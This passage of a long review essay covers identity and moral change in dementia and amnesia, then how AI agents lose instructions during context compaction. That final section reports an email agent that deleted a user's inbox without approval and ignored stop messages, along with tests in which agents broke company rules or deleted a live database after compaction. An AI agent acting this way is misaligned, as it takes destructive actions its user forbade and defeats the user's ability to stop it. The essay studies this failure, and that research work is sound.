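Strohminger and Nichols also asked relatives how much their relationship with the patient had deteriorated since the illness began. Relationships had deteriorated more when the patient had changed more morally, with a coefficient of 0.59. The researchers argue that perceived identity change explains this link completely, because moral change makes a patient seem like someone else, and this damages the relationship.

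The coefficient from moral change to perceived identity change is 0.75, and the one from identity change to a worse relationship is 0.70. Their product, about 0.53, is nearly all of the total effect of 0.59. The remaining 0.06 was not reliably different from zero.

A worsening relationship could also lead people to perceive a change in identity. For example, a husband becomes selfish, the marriage deteriorates, and his wife then comes to see him as a different person. Strohminger and Nichols tested this order as well. The coefficient from a worse relationship to identity change was 0.42, and because this was lower than 0.70, they preferred their original account.

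They also report a "total" effect of 0.50 for moral change on identity in the reversed model. This looks more like the direct effect, the part that does not run through the relationship. The indirect effect through the relationship is 0.59 × 0.42, or about 0.25, and subtracting that from 0.75 leaves 0.50. If so, the state of the relationship accounts for about a third of the link between moral change and identity, while perceived identity change accounts for almost all of the link between moral change and the relationship.

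Their account predicts this asymmetry, but the way they measured the variables could also explain it. They used four questions to measure identity change and, it seems, only one to measure how the relationship had deteriorated. A poorly measured middle step will seem to explain less than it does. The questions also overlap in meaning, since a wife who says her husband seems like a stranger is already describing her marriage.

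Because relatives answered everything at one time, no statistical model of their answers can show which change came first. To find out, researchers would have to follow families from early in the illness. *The quality of family relationships in dementia* describes a study that followed carers for three years. They rated the relationship clearly lower at three years than at either six months or one year, with falls in closeness and shared activities. But they were rating the relationship, not whether the patient still seemed the same person, so their ratings can't show which change came first either. No later study seems to have repeated the 2015 survey with new families, let alone followed them over time.

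### Husbands and wives as carers

Some smaller studies use the Birmingham Relationship Continuity Measure, a questionnaire for people who care for a spouse or partner. It covers whether the partner still feels like the same person, but also whether the carer still loves them, whether the two still feel like a couple, whether the relationship has become one between nurse and patient, and how much the carer grieves. A high score means the relationship feels like a continuation of what it was before the illness.

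Lewis and Riley (2021), in *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced*, gave it to 35 carers, all of whom remembered their earlier relationship as satisfying. Scores were lower when the partner was aggressive or otherwise difficult to live with (a correlation of −.59), needed more help with daily activities (−.66) or had trouble communicating (−.50). The correlation with memory problems was only −.22 and was not reliable.

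This result is only weak evidence that memory matters little. The partners averaged 5.8 on a memory scale from 0 to 7, so nearly all of them had severe memory problems, and the study had few people with milder problems to compare them with. The items on the scale also agreed poorly with one another, and Lewis and Riley advise caution about the result. With 35 people, a correlation of −.22 is compatible with anything from about −.51 to .12.

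The strong correlation with needing help in daily activities was unexpected, and it is hard to explain if only moral change matters. It remained after the researchers controlled for difficult behaviour and communication. Lewis and Riley think that needing help may be a rough measure of how much of the partner's earlier life has been lost entirely. Even so, dependence didn't determine how carers felt. The most dependent partner scored 58 out of 60 for needing help, yet the carer's sense of continuity was average for the group.

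A study of 25 spouses by Riley, Achiampong and colleagues (2018) counts more directly against the idea that memory is irrelevant. Their list of care needs included a cognitive scale, with items such as forgetfulness, and a behavioural scale, with items such as wandering. Continuity was lower when either kind of need was greater. Forgetful partners may also have behaved worse, so this doesn't prove that forgetting itself mattered, but it makes a flat claim of "no impact" hard to maintain.

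The evidence about behaviour is more consistent. Poveda and colleagues (2017), in *Social Cognition, Behaviour and Relationship Continuity in Dementia of the Alzheimer Type*, studied 27 couples in which one partner had AD. The more behavioural and psychiatric problems the patient had, the less continuity the other partner felt (a correlation of −.70). Among the specific problems, apathy had the strongest correlation (−.64), followed by disinhibition (−.53) and agitation (−.51). Irritability had no reliable correlation, although it would seem likely to strain a marriage.

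The patients also took tests in which they watched short films of actors and had to recognise emotions, sarcasm and lies. They did much worse than their partners, but their scores were not reliably related to how much continuity their partners felt. A husband might fail to recognise sadness on an actor's face and still seem himself to his wife, perhaps because he still behaves affectionately. The study was small and could have missed a modest link, but the result suggests that spouses judge by behaviour and not directly by the mental capacity behind it. A wife would seldom have to judge a man like Jim, who supposedly has lost his conscience but behaves as before, because she would first have to know that his conscience was gone.

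Carers' distress is unlikely to fully explain their reports of less continuity, although exhausted or unhappy carers may see everything as worse, including the patient's behaviour. In the couples with AD, anxious and depressed partners did report less continuity. But after Poveda and colleagues accounted for the partner's mood, the patient's behaviour explained another 24 per cent of the variation in reported continuity. Riley et al. (2016) add that dementia's effect on a spouse probably depends on how the spouse interprets the changes as well as on the changes themselves.

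How a carer explains her partner's behaviour may affect whether she still sees him as the same person. Lewis and Riley suggest that a carer who takes aggression for deliberate hostility will find it harder to see the partner she loved, and that she might keep more of her sense of continuity if she understood that he meant her no harm. But when Riley and colleagues asked the 25 spouses in their study to explain behaviour such as repeated questions or disturbed sleep, those who felt less continuity more often blamed the dementia. Those who felt more continuity tended to mention the partner's own thoughts, feelings or history. This link was no longer reliable once the researchers took the partner's care needs into account. Attributing behaviour to the illness may protect the partner from blame, or it may lead the carer to see him as a patient rather than as her husband.

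### What carers and clinicians say in interviews

Interviews let people use their own words instead of the scale a questionnaire gives them. Strohminger and Nichols quote the wife of an FTD patient who said it was "as if a different person has crawled into" her husband's skin. A recent review of interview studies, *Views on dementia among informal caregivers of people with dementia*, reports that carers in several studies described changes in personality, or said the patient might even become a different person altogether. Some had come to dislike the patient, whom they saw as manipulative, rude or selfish. Others could not distinguish the patient's personality from the symptoms.

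Castro‐Suarez, Illanes‐Manrique and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 relatives of FTD patients for *Attitudes and Perceptions of Caregivers of person with Frontotemporal Dementia in Peru*. Husbands and wives named their partner's absence as a main source of stress, although they still lived together. Sons and daughters talked more about taking charge of the family and putting off their own plans. Most respondents to the 2015 survey were spouses, so its results may not describe how sons and daughters see a parent.

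Spouses also differ from one another. Lewis and Riley's typology of couples ranges from those whose bond feels unbroken to the "unmarried marrieds", who feel married in name only. Researchers have tried to understand how such differences arise by interviewing a few people at length. *The Dynamics of Continuity and Discontinuity for Women Caring for a Spouse with Dementia* (Walters, Oyebode and Riley, 2010), for example, draws on interviews with six wives. Such interviews show that some people feel they have lost someone who is still alive, but not how common the feeling is. The phrase "a different person" is also as ambiguous in an interview as in an experiment.

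Clinicians have contributed very little to this evidence. The closest we have to their own view comes from interviews about brain tumours in *Defining the symptoms of personality and behaviour changes in brain tumour patients*. A clinical psychologist said that when someone who was always loving, attentive and kind becomes harsh and critical, the family have "lost the person" and grieve although he is alive. A nurse had heard carers say they no longer knew who the patient was. The psychologist's example is a moral change, or at least a loss of kindness, as we would expect from the survey of relatives. But both clinicians were describing what families go through, not judging whether the patient was still the same person.

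Nobody seems to have asked clinicians for such judgments systematically, and they may not be the best people to ask. A neurologist usually meets a patient after the illness has begun, and so can't compare him with how he was before. Clinicians could instead assess the patient's memory and conduct, while relatives judge whether he still seems himself. A wife's feelings about her husband could then no longer affect both sets of ratings, and memory would get a fairer test than a single questionnaire item provides.

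## Patient studies: what amnesia and dementia leave intact

Researchers have tested what patients still know about their own character and whether they would still say that stealing is wrong. A relative can say whether a patient still seems like himself, but can't answer either of these questions for him. The results also bear on whether a person can lose his memories and keep his character, or the reverse, which the vignette experiments stipulated.

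### Traits without memories of events

You might judge whether you are generous by recalling times when you gave or refused help, or you might simply know, as you know your own address. Healthy people remember both specific events and a general summary of their character, so experiments on them can't easily show which they use. Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002), in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*, point out that amnesia can separate the two. If a patient can't remember the events, any accurate answer he gives about his character must come from somewhere else.

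The best-known such patient is K.C. After a motorcycle accident, he could not recall anything he had ever done or experienced, though he kept most of his general knowledge. The psychologist Endel Tulving asked him on two occasions which adjectives on a list described him. His two sets of answers matched each other 78 per cent of the time and matched his mother's ratings of him 73 per cent of the time.

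D.B. lost every memory of his own past in his late seventies, when his heart stopped and his brain was deprived of oxygen. *Sameness and the self* (Klein, 2014) reports that he had also forgotten many facts, including the year of his birth and the names of his childhood friends, and that he thought the British had discovered America in 1812. Yet he rated his own traits as reliably as healthy people of his age, and his ratings matched his daughter's view of him. He could not describe her traits accurately, so his knowledge of his own traits was not just part of a general knowledge of what the people around him were like.

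The third case, W.J., was an 18-year-old student who hit her head and forgot most of the previous six or seven months, including her first term at college. While she had amnesia, she rated what she had been like at college. A month later, when her memories had returned, she gave the same description. Klein and colleagues point out that she had never lost her older memories and might have based her first ratings on them. This objection doesn't apply to K.C. or D.B., who had no such memories.

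K.C. knew his own traits without remembering events, and one well-documented case like his is enough to refute the claim that such knowledge requires remembering events. But one case can't show how common this is, and other patients may differ. Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*, describe S.G., who lost memories of his past after his brain was short of oxygen, and who was also less certain about his own traits. These cases also don't settle how patients judge their own traits. Klein and his co-workers think that patients consult a stored summary, while *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* argues that they may work out the answer by introspection.

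These tests measured what patients know about their character, not whether they kept it. We know less about whether K.C. was still the man he had been. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him at 60 as polite, cooperative and friendly, so losing his memories had not made him unkind. But he was rather reserved, whereas he and others remembered his earlier self as an extrovert who loved thrills. The accident damaged many parts of his brain, so we can't attribute this change to his amnesia, and the change was more in personality than in morals. None of these studies measured how honestly or kindly patients behaved before and after losing their memory.

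D.B. distinguished similarity from numerical identity without being prompted to. When Klein asked him whether he felt like the same person as before his heart attack, D.B. answered "well not really", because he couldn't remember as he used to. But he added that if the question was whether he, D.B., had lived a long life, then of course he had.

### A woman who knew her former self

K.R., a retired school counsellor of 76 with advanced AD, could not name a pencil or draw a clock face, and she sometimes believed that her late husband was alive. She scored 9 out of 30 on a standard test of cognitive function, where anything below 23 is clearly abnormal. Klein, Cosmides and Costabile (2003), in *Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer’s Dementia*, gave her a list of traits, such as "stubborn", and asked whether each one described her. They repeated the test two weeks later and compared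 her answers with those of people who knew her:

| Person K.R. described | Her answers compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Herself | her own answers two weeks later | .86 |
| Herself | her daughter's view of her now | .31 (not reliable) |
| Herself | her carer's view of her now | −.11 (not reliable) |
| Herself | her daughter's view of her before the illness | .59 |
| Herself | her son-in-law's view of her before the illness | .79 |
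| Her daughter | her daughter's view of herself | .65 |
| Her carer | her own answers two weeks later | .34 (not reliable) |
| Her carer | the carer's view of himself | .18 (not reliable) |

K.R.'s family said that her personality had changed dramatically, but she seemed unaware of it and consistently described herself as she had been before the illness. She also knew what her daughter, whom she had known since long before the illness, was like, but not the carer who had looked after her for two and a half years. Two healthy women of about her age in the same home, who had known the carer for about as long, described him much as he described himself, so old age alone doesn't explain K.R.'s failure.

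Favourable bias could also explain some of these correlations. People tend to describe themselves favourably, and a daughter may remember her mother favourably too. Because the listed traits ranged from admirable to unattractive, two flattering descriptions would agree even if neither was very accurate. If K.R. had merely ticked the pleasant words, however, she should also have described her carer consistently, and she didn't. She may have flattered only the people she loved, but the simpler explanation is that she still knew what they had been like.

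K.C. could keep his picture of himself up to date, but K.R. could not. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* attributes the difference to semantic memory. K.C.'s was nearly intact, so he could still learn new facts about his own traits, while K.R. had great trouble learning new facts of any kind. If this is right, K.R. kept her knowledge of her character after much of the character itself had changed. Her case is therefore good evidence that knowledge of one's traits can outlast most other knowledge, but poor evidence that character outlasts memory.

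### Describing oneself with Alzheimer's disease

Group studies are less reassuring about self-knowledge in AD. According to *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions*, Addis and Tippett (2004) asked people with mild to moderate AD and healthy older people questions about who they were. Patients who had lost more of their autobiographical memory gave fewer and vaguer answers and described themselves more negatively. Losing memories of childhood and early adulthood impoverished the answers most.

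This conflicts with the single cases less than it seems. K.C. and K.R. only had to accept or reject words someone else had chosen, whereas Addis and Tippett's participants had to think of answers themselves. That is harder for anyone who struggles to find words, as many people with AD do. A woman with AD might say little in reply to "Who are you?" and still recognise that "patient" describes her and "reckless" doesn't. AD also tends to damage memory and language together as it advances, so we can't conclude from the correlation that the missing memories caused the thinner descriptions.

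When patients answer set questions, their picture of themselves looks more stable. *Sense of identity in advanced Alzheimer's dementia* compared 16 patients, some with severe dementia, with 16 healthy residents of the same institution. The patients' sense of identity was broadly preserved, and their answers were consistent over two weeks. In *Boosting Autobiographical Memory and the Sense of Identity of Alzheimer Patients*, only three of 20 patients changed their answers significantly between two sessions, and they mostly gave the same answers more emphatically.

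Episodic memory also disappears gradually. *Autobiographical memory in Alzheimer’s disease*, a systematic review, reports that people in the mild to moderate stages can often still recall some of the events they think made them who they are. They recall these events in less detail than healthy people do, but rate them as no less central to their identity. Addis and Tippett's result and the single cases suggest that memories of events help people give a rich account of themselves, but that people can know their main traits without those memories.

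### Knowing the rules in frontotemporal dementia

Doctors recognise the behavioural form of FTD chiefly by changes in how someone treats other people. Patients become less responsive to others' feelings and lose personal warmth. They may also break social norms, for example by making rude remarks or telling strangers about private matters. Many don't notice that they have changed, or don't see why it should bother anyone.

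Patients with mild behavioural FTD seem to still know the social rules. Baez, Manes and colleagues (2014), in *Primary empathy deficits in frontotemporal dementia*, used a questionnaire to ask 37 such patients and 30 healthy people whether each of 22 kinds of behaviour would be acceptable in front of an acquaintance. On average, the patients wrongly approved of 2.4 and the healthy participants of 2.0. The patients also wrongly disapproved of slightly more (4.6 against 4.1), but neither difference was reliable.

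Participants then watched short animations in which one person hurt another, either on purpose or by accident, and said how sad they felt for the victim. The patients reported less concern. Their poorer reasoning, self-control and recognition of emotions did not account for this, which is why Baez and colleagues call it a primary deficit. (They say that they matched the groups for age, but their table gives averages of 66 and 55, so there is probably an error in one or the other.)

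Moral dilemmas produce a similar split. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can pull a switch that sends it down another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Both actions kill one person to save five, but most healthy people who would pull the switch refuse to push the man. A common explanation is that the thought of pushing him provokes a quick emotional reaction that overrides the comparison of five lives with one.

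*Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 studies of this kind. One compared 26 people with FTD, 26 with AD and 26 healthy people. All three groups still knew moral norms and could make impersonal judgments, such as in the switch case, but the FTD group had difficulty with quick, emotionally driven judgments. Another study compared 10 people with behavioural FTD, 11 with AD and 13 healthy people. The patients with behavioural FTD were more willing than the others to cause harm, but only in the personal dilemma. The other two groups found the personal dilemma more arousing than the impersonal one and felt more conflict over it, but this difference was much smaller in the patients with behavioural FTD.

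A smaller study in the review gives more direct evidence about moral knowledge, because it compared patients with one another. Thirteen patients with behavioural FTD said they would push the man and nine said they would not. The two groups did not differ in moral knowledge, but those who would push him were worse at reading other people's feelings. With 22 patients, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in knowledge, so it is supporting evidence at most.

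But moral knowledge isn't always intact in FTD. When 21 patients judged stories about harm, they were more lenient than healthy people towards someone who tried and failed to hurt another person, and harsher on someone who caused harm by accident. They gave too little weight to intentions, which is a fault in moral judgment and not only in feeling. In a study of 26 patients, most made normal choices in moral dilemmas, but 61.5 per cent said they felt "extremely good" afterwards, even when the choice was painful. Patients whose feelings were least appropriate also tended to know less about social norms. Knowledge and feeling may therefore decline together in some patients, though knowledge often lasts longer.

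Patients who make harsh choices in moral dilemmas may still have kind values. In *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients and seven healthy people about seven dilemmas. Both groups chose to sacrifice individuals for the general good about equally often, and the patients explained their choices mainly in terms of kindness and altruism. The groups differed more in the emotions they described. Patients made 10 of the 12 mentions of joy, and healthy participants made five of the six mentions of guilt. The study is tiny, but it suggests that we shouldn't call these patients callous because of their dilemma scores. Their stated values may also tell us little about their conduct, since the same disease leads many people to treat their families badly.

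A person can know a rule without being disposed to follow it. A man may know that he shouldn't comment on a stranger's weight, give the right answer on a questionnaire, and still make such a comment in the supermarket. He has time to recall the rule when he fills in the questionnaire, but in the supermarket he has to feel, at the right moment, that the remark would hurt. *The neurobiology of moral sense* (Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues, 2013) draws a similar lesson from Phineas Gage, although the tests of FTD patients are better evidence than his much-embellished story.

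Jim in the transplant story lost both his moral judgment and his concern for others, whereas people with behavioural FTD typically lose much of their concern but keep much of their judgment.

### Criminal behaviour in the two diseases

Capitani and colleagues deliberately left out studies of cheating and dishonesty, so their review covers judgment and not conduct. For conduct we can look at how often patients break the law. Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025), in *Criminal minds in dementia*, pooled 14 studies with 236,360 patients in total, 94 per cent of whom had AD. These are the average rates across studies:

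| Disease | Patients with criminal behaviour |
|---|---|
| Behavioural FTD | 52.8% |
| FTD, all forms | 41.8% |
| AD | 12.3% |
| Parkinson's disease and related conditions | 6.4% |

Schroeter and colleagues counted anything from urinating in public and fare-dodging to assault and homicide, and most of the offences were minor, so a rate of over half doesn't mean that half of these patients are dangerous. The absolute rates are also uncertain because the studies used different sources, such as medical records and police registers. The comparison between diseases is more trustworthy because some studies measured both in the same way. In those studies, the odds of criminal behaviour were about eight times higher in behavioural FTD than in AD. One of the pooled studies, *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, found a difference in the same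 direction among 220 Swedish patients whose diagnoses pathologists had confirmed by examining their brains.

Most of the FTD patients who offended had no earlier criminal record, which suggests that the disease changed their behaviour. In a Finnish study of police records, both FTD and AD patients committed more offences than the general population in the four years before diagnosis. After diagnosis, offending fell to the population's level or below. Families may watch patients more closely once they know about the illness, and patients have fewer chances to drive or shop alone as the disease advances, so the fall does not necessarily mean that their character had recovered.

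The same offence can also have different causes. *Delinquentes Verhalten im Rahmen frontotemporaler Demenzen und der Alzheimer-Erkrankung* (Haußmann, Krug and colleagues, 2021), a German review, attributes offences in FTD largely to lost empathy and weakened self-control. Offences in AD are less often violent and more often follow from cognitive problems. For example, a woman with AD might leave a shop with a jar of coffee because she has forgotten that she hasn't paid, while a man with FTD might take the jar because he wants it, even though he can say that this is theft. Only the man's behaviour is good evidence of a change in moral character, so some of the 12.3 per cent in AD may reflect failing memory and judgment rather than a change in character.

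### Neither disease removes one faculty

People with AD don't lose only memory, and people with FTD don't lose only character, so comparing the two diseases is not like comparing two versions of Jim's story. In one of the studies that Capitani and colleagues reviewed, 25 people with AD did worse than 20 healthy people in an interview about moral problems, apparently because they had trouble with abstract reasoning. People with AD usually keep their aversion to hurting others, but their personality can change a great deal, as K.R.'s did.

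People with FTD often have memory problems too. In *Who am I?*, patients with behavioural FTD recalled about six words from a list of 16, while healthy participants recalled about 11. The study reports that these patients had a weakened sense of self, but its results can't show whether their changed character or their poorer memory was responsible. The patients were asked to say as many things about themselves as they could, and some may have said little because they were slow to find words of any kind. In a separate test, they could think of only about ten words beginning with P in a minute, compared with about 18 for healthy participants.

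Amnesia from an injury comes closer to removing a single faculty. K.C. kept his intelligence and language, but his brain damage was widespread and his personality changed, so even he lost more than his memory. There seems to be no equally clear case of someone who lost his moral character and nothing else.

### Patients as witnesses to their own change

Relatives may be biased by grief or resentment, but patients can't always tell whether they have changed. To notice a change, you have to compare what you were like before with what you are like now, and K.R. knew only what she had been like before. If a researcher had asked her whether she was still the same person, she would probably have said yes, sincerely and consistently, while her family saw someone very different.

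Doctors call a patient's unawareness of his own deficits anosognosia. *Anosognosia, autobiographical memory and self knowledge in Alzheimer's disease* proposes that in Alzheimer's it comes partly from a failure to update self-knowledge. A man who forgets that he got lost yesterday will go on believing that he has a good sense of direction. But unawareness varies with the stage of the disease. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* mentions evidence that people with mild dementia can still use their memories to think about whether they have remained the same, and that they worry about it more than healthy people do. D.B. also knew that something was wrong with his memory, even though he couldn't remember what it had been like before.

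Patients with FTD have poor insight into the changes that researchers most want to ask them about. Someone who no longer sees that his jokes hurt people can't be expected to report that he has become unkind. Baez and colleagues therefore relied on carers to confirm that the patients' personality and social behaviour had changed.

Klein defends patients' self-reports by saying that what matters is whether someone's beliefs about his traits remain stable, even if other people disagree with them. Stability is a reasonable test of whether a self-image has survived, but not of whether it is still accurate, because a man who has turned cruel and always describes himself as gentle would pass. Klein and colleagues could distinguish survival from accuracy in K.R.'s case only because her daughter could describe her both as she was and as she had been.

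## Evidence from AI agents: what context compaction keeps and loses

K.R.'s daughter had to rely on memory to describe her mother before and after the illness. Researchers who study AI agents have a better record because they can save an agent's whole context before compaction, compare it with the summary that replaces it, and run the same model on either text. They have found that agents can usually continue their task after compaction but often lose instructions about how to work and what to leave alone.

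### One cycle of compaction

The software that runs an agent counts the context in tokens (words or parts of words) and starts compaction before they reach the model's limit. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a 2026 guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes four steps:

1. The software detects that the context has passed a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens.
2. Claude writes a summary of the conversation so far.
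3. The software puts the summary in a labelled block.
4. Claude continues from that block, and the software drops every message before it.

The content of the summary depends partly on the prompt. In its default prompt, Anthropic asks for anything that would help Claude make progress on the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention the user's preferences or prohibitions. Developers can write their own prompt, which replaces the default completely. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, uses a more explicit prompt, under which the summary should include "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist" and important technical decisions with the reasons for them. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used this prompt in their experiments for *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.

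Compaction usually leaves the system prompt alone. These are the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation, and the software sends them to the model again along with the summary. Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, restores several other things too. Anthropic describes what happens to each part of a session:

| Part of the context | After compaction |
|---|---|
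| System prompt, the project's main instruction file and saved memory | Reload in full |
| Conversation and tool results | A summary replaces them |
| Files that Claude read or edited | Claude Code reads up to five of them again, but gives only the location of any file over 5,000 tokens |
| Rules that apply only to certain files | The summary replaces them along with the conversation |
| Instructions for special tasks ("skills") that Claude has used | Return, but long ones lose their endings and the oldest may drop out |

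The material in the first row survives compaction because, as Anthropic explains, it lies outside the message history. A rule that applies only to certain files enters the history when Claude opens one of those files, so compaction can remove it. Anthropic advises users to move any rule that must survive compaction into the project's main instruction file.

Products differ in how much they keep word for word. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a newer option that summarises only the older turns and leaves the latest ones unchanged. OpenAI replaces the earlier conversation with an encrypted item that people aren't meant to read, so nobody can check it for a missing instruction. One of OpenAI's methods also seems to keep everything the user wrote, since Bifrost, which documents a compatible service, describes the output as the user's messages plus the encrypted item. With that method,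 a prohibition the user typed would survive even if the encrypted item left it out.

The point at which compaction starts also varies. An example in OpenAI's *Compaction* sets it at 200,000 tokens. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* gives a default of 90 per cent of the model's limit, and Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the same default.

After compaction, the summary is the agent's only record of the conversation, as *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out. When the context fills up again, the model summarises that summary and whatever came after it. Anything the summary omits is therefore permanently lost unless it is also stored elsewhere, such as in a file, or somebody repeats it.

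### Facts, past events and reasons

Most of the evidence on the loss of facts, events and reasons comes from how well agents perform after compaction. Researchers have measured the loss of instructions more directly.

Salle and colleagues gave agents three kinds of long task: replicating machine-learning papers, rebuilding a program from scratch and training a small language model. They varied the threshold that triggered compaction between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, although GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, was more sensitive to the threshold. Its paper-replication score was 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more.

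The scores probably held up because the agents' work was on disk. An agent with no record of having edited a file can still open the file and find the edit. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 in AppWorld, a test environment whose applications keep their state. When the agents had less room and compressed their context more often, they solved tasks less consistently, but most tasks remained solvable. They also took more steps, apparently because they had to rediscover what the summary had left out.

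Compaction can lose facts that an agent can't look up again. Salle and colleagues cite a test in which a GPT-5 agent that used compaction scored 70.5 on a set of web-research questions but 0.1 on a task whose answer depends on almost every line of a long text. The tasks differ in other ways too, but a summary could easily keep the answer to one question and lose the details of thousands of lines. Salle and colleagues also mention a test of fact retention by Zahn and Chana, in which losses grew over successive compactions.

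According to *FOCUS* (2026), which presents a method for compressing an agent's history, the compressed version need not reconstruct every past event, only the states and constraints that affect what the agent does later. For example, a summary might record that the tests now pass but leave out the three failed attempts that came first. None of these papers counts how many events the summaries keep.

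In the closest test of whether losing reasons matters, Salle and colleagues removed the model's older reasoning before it wrote the summary. GPT-5.4's score for replicating papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while the other two models did no worse. Their files and messages may have contained enough of the reasons, or the models may not have needed them. In another version, the researchers saved the entire conversation in a file that the agent could consult at any time. A complete record evidently doesn't help much if the agent doesn't look in the right place, since no model's score improved and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

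### Preferences, methods and prohibitions

For instructions, researchers can check directly whether each one is still in the summary. Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions in which people had worked with Claude Code. A language model picked out 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied, and then judged whether the next summary conveyed each of them. The summaries lost 19 per cent overall (24.5 per cent according to a second judge), but the rate depended heavily on the kind of instruction:

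| Kind of instruction | Invented example | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | "Add a search box" | 6.2% |
| How to work | "Let me review each step" | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | "Don't touch the login page" | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue, and that it needs the rules only to continue correctly. Repetition may matter too. A search box comes up repeatedly while the agent is building it, but if the agent obeys the rule about the login page, nobody may have a reason to mention that rule.

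The program-building task had three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. They appeared once, in the first message, so they lasted only if each new summary repeated them. The models differed enormously:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules missing | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.73 |
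| Summaries missing at least one rule | 43% | 90% | 99% |
| Summaries missing all three | 0% | 25% | 80% |

A human checked 110 of these summaries and mostly agreed with the automatic judge. Where they disagreed, the judge had usually overstated how much the summary preserved, so the true losses may be slightly larger. All three models wrote their summaries in OpenCode, so the figures for the two GPT models don't measure how well OpenAI's encrypted compaction preserves rules.

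On average, 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Part of this rise may come from the mix of models. The GPT models tended to compact more often than Claude and lost more rules from the start, so they probably wrote most of the later summaries. But it makes sense that missing rules accumulate, since a model can't copy a rule from a summary that no longer contains it.

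In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much heavier losses. They wrote 15 instructions of five types and inserted them into long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. On average, only 17 per cent survived one compaction. Preferences tended to survive best, but at most 36 per cent of them did, with the model gpt-oss-120b. Instructions about how to reach an answer or carry out an action did worst with every method.

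Differences in test design may partly explain why 81 per cent of constraints survived in the coding sessions and only 17 per cent here. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller, openly available models, along with two methods that shorten text without a language model's summary and kept almost nothing. They also created each long chat artificially by joining about 128 separate conversations on similar subjects, with the instruction at the beginning, so a summariser might treat the instruction as out of date. Joining conversations can't be the whole explanation, because losses were also heavy in research tasks that each came from a single session. In a further test with 126 instructions from real software projects, no method kept more than 28.6 per cent. The coding sessions are probably a better guide to what Claude Code users experience, but neither figure is a general rate for compaction.

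### A deleted inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported a case in February 2026 that fits these measurements. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. In a post that Willison reproduces, she wrote that she had added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked in a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she said the agent lost her instruction in the process. It started deleting emails and ignored several messages telling it to stop, so she finally ran to the computer it was running on.

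Accounts differ on how much she lost. Goldman (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, wrote that the agent deleted her entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says she lost a huge chunk of it, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

Yue diagnosed the cause herself, and nobody seems to have published the summary that would confirm it. She also said she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but might have missed one. A lost instruction could explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it continued after she told it to stop, since those messages came later.

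Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the case. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told to. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and sent the agent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails without approval after compaction in 30 of them.

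The agent deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8 per cent) and in 28 of the 75 where it didn't (37 per cent). This is good evidence that Yue's explanation is plausible, although it can't establish what happened to her. When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, unauthorised deletions fell only to 13 sessions. The summary itself may have encouraged deletions, because in at least one session it described the task as deleting spam and promotional emails, when the user had only asked for suggestions.

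### Weights, re-sent instructions and session norms

An agent's character, loosely meaning its lasting ways of behaving, has at least three sources. Some dispositions come from training and are stored in the weights. Some come from instructions that the software resends at every step. Others come from norms, promises and corrections that arose during the session, and these may exist only in the conversation.

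Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether it matters where a rule stands. (This is not the Chen who studied causal centrality.) In each scenario an agent learns a company rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and does some routine work. After compaction, the user asks for something that breaks the rule. Chen put the same rules in different places and measured how much compaction increased violations across three models:

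| Where the rule stood | Increase in violations (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| System message, which compaction preserved | 0 |
| Earlier instruction from the user | 50 |
| Memory entry in the conversation | 45 |
| Result from a tool | 33 |

The rules were the same, so their content can't explain the difference. Labelling a rule "memory" doesn't protect it either. Claude Code reloads its saved memory after compaction, but the memory entries in Chen's test were part of the history that the model summarised.

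Dispositions in the weights survived compaction much better. Across seven models, compaction raised violations of company rules by 50 points but violations of common safety norms by only 6. It didn't change how often agents disclosed a customer's social security number or switched off security logging. Most models already refuse such requests without an instruction, so losing the instruction has little effect. But training didn't cover everything. Violations rose by 14 points for deleting a live database and by 10 for reading a private security key.

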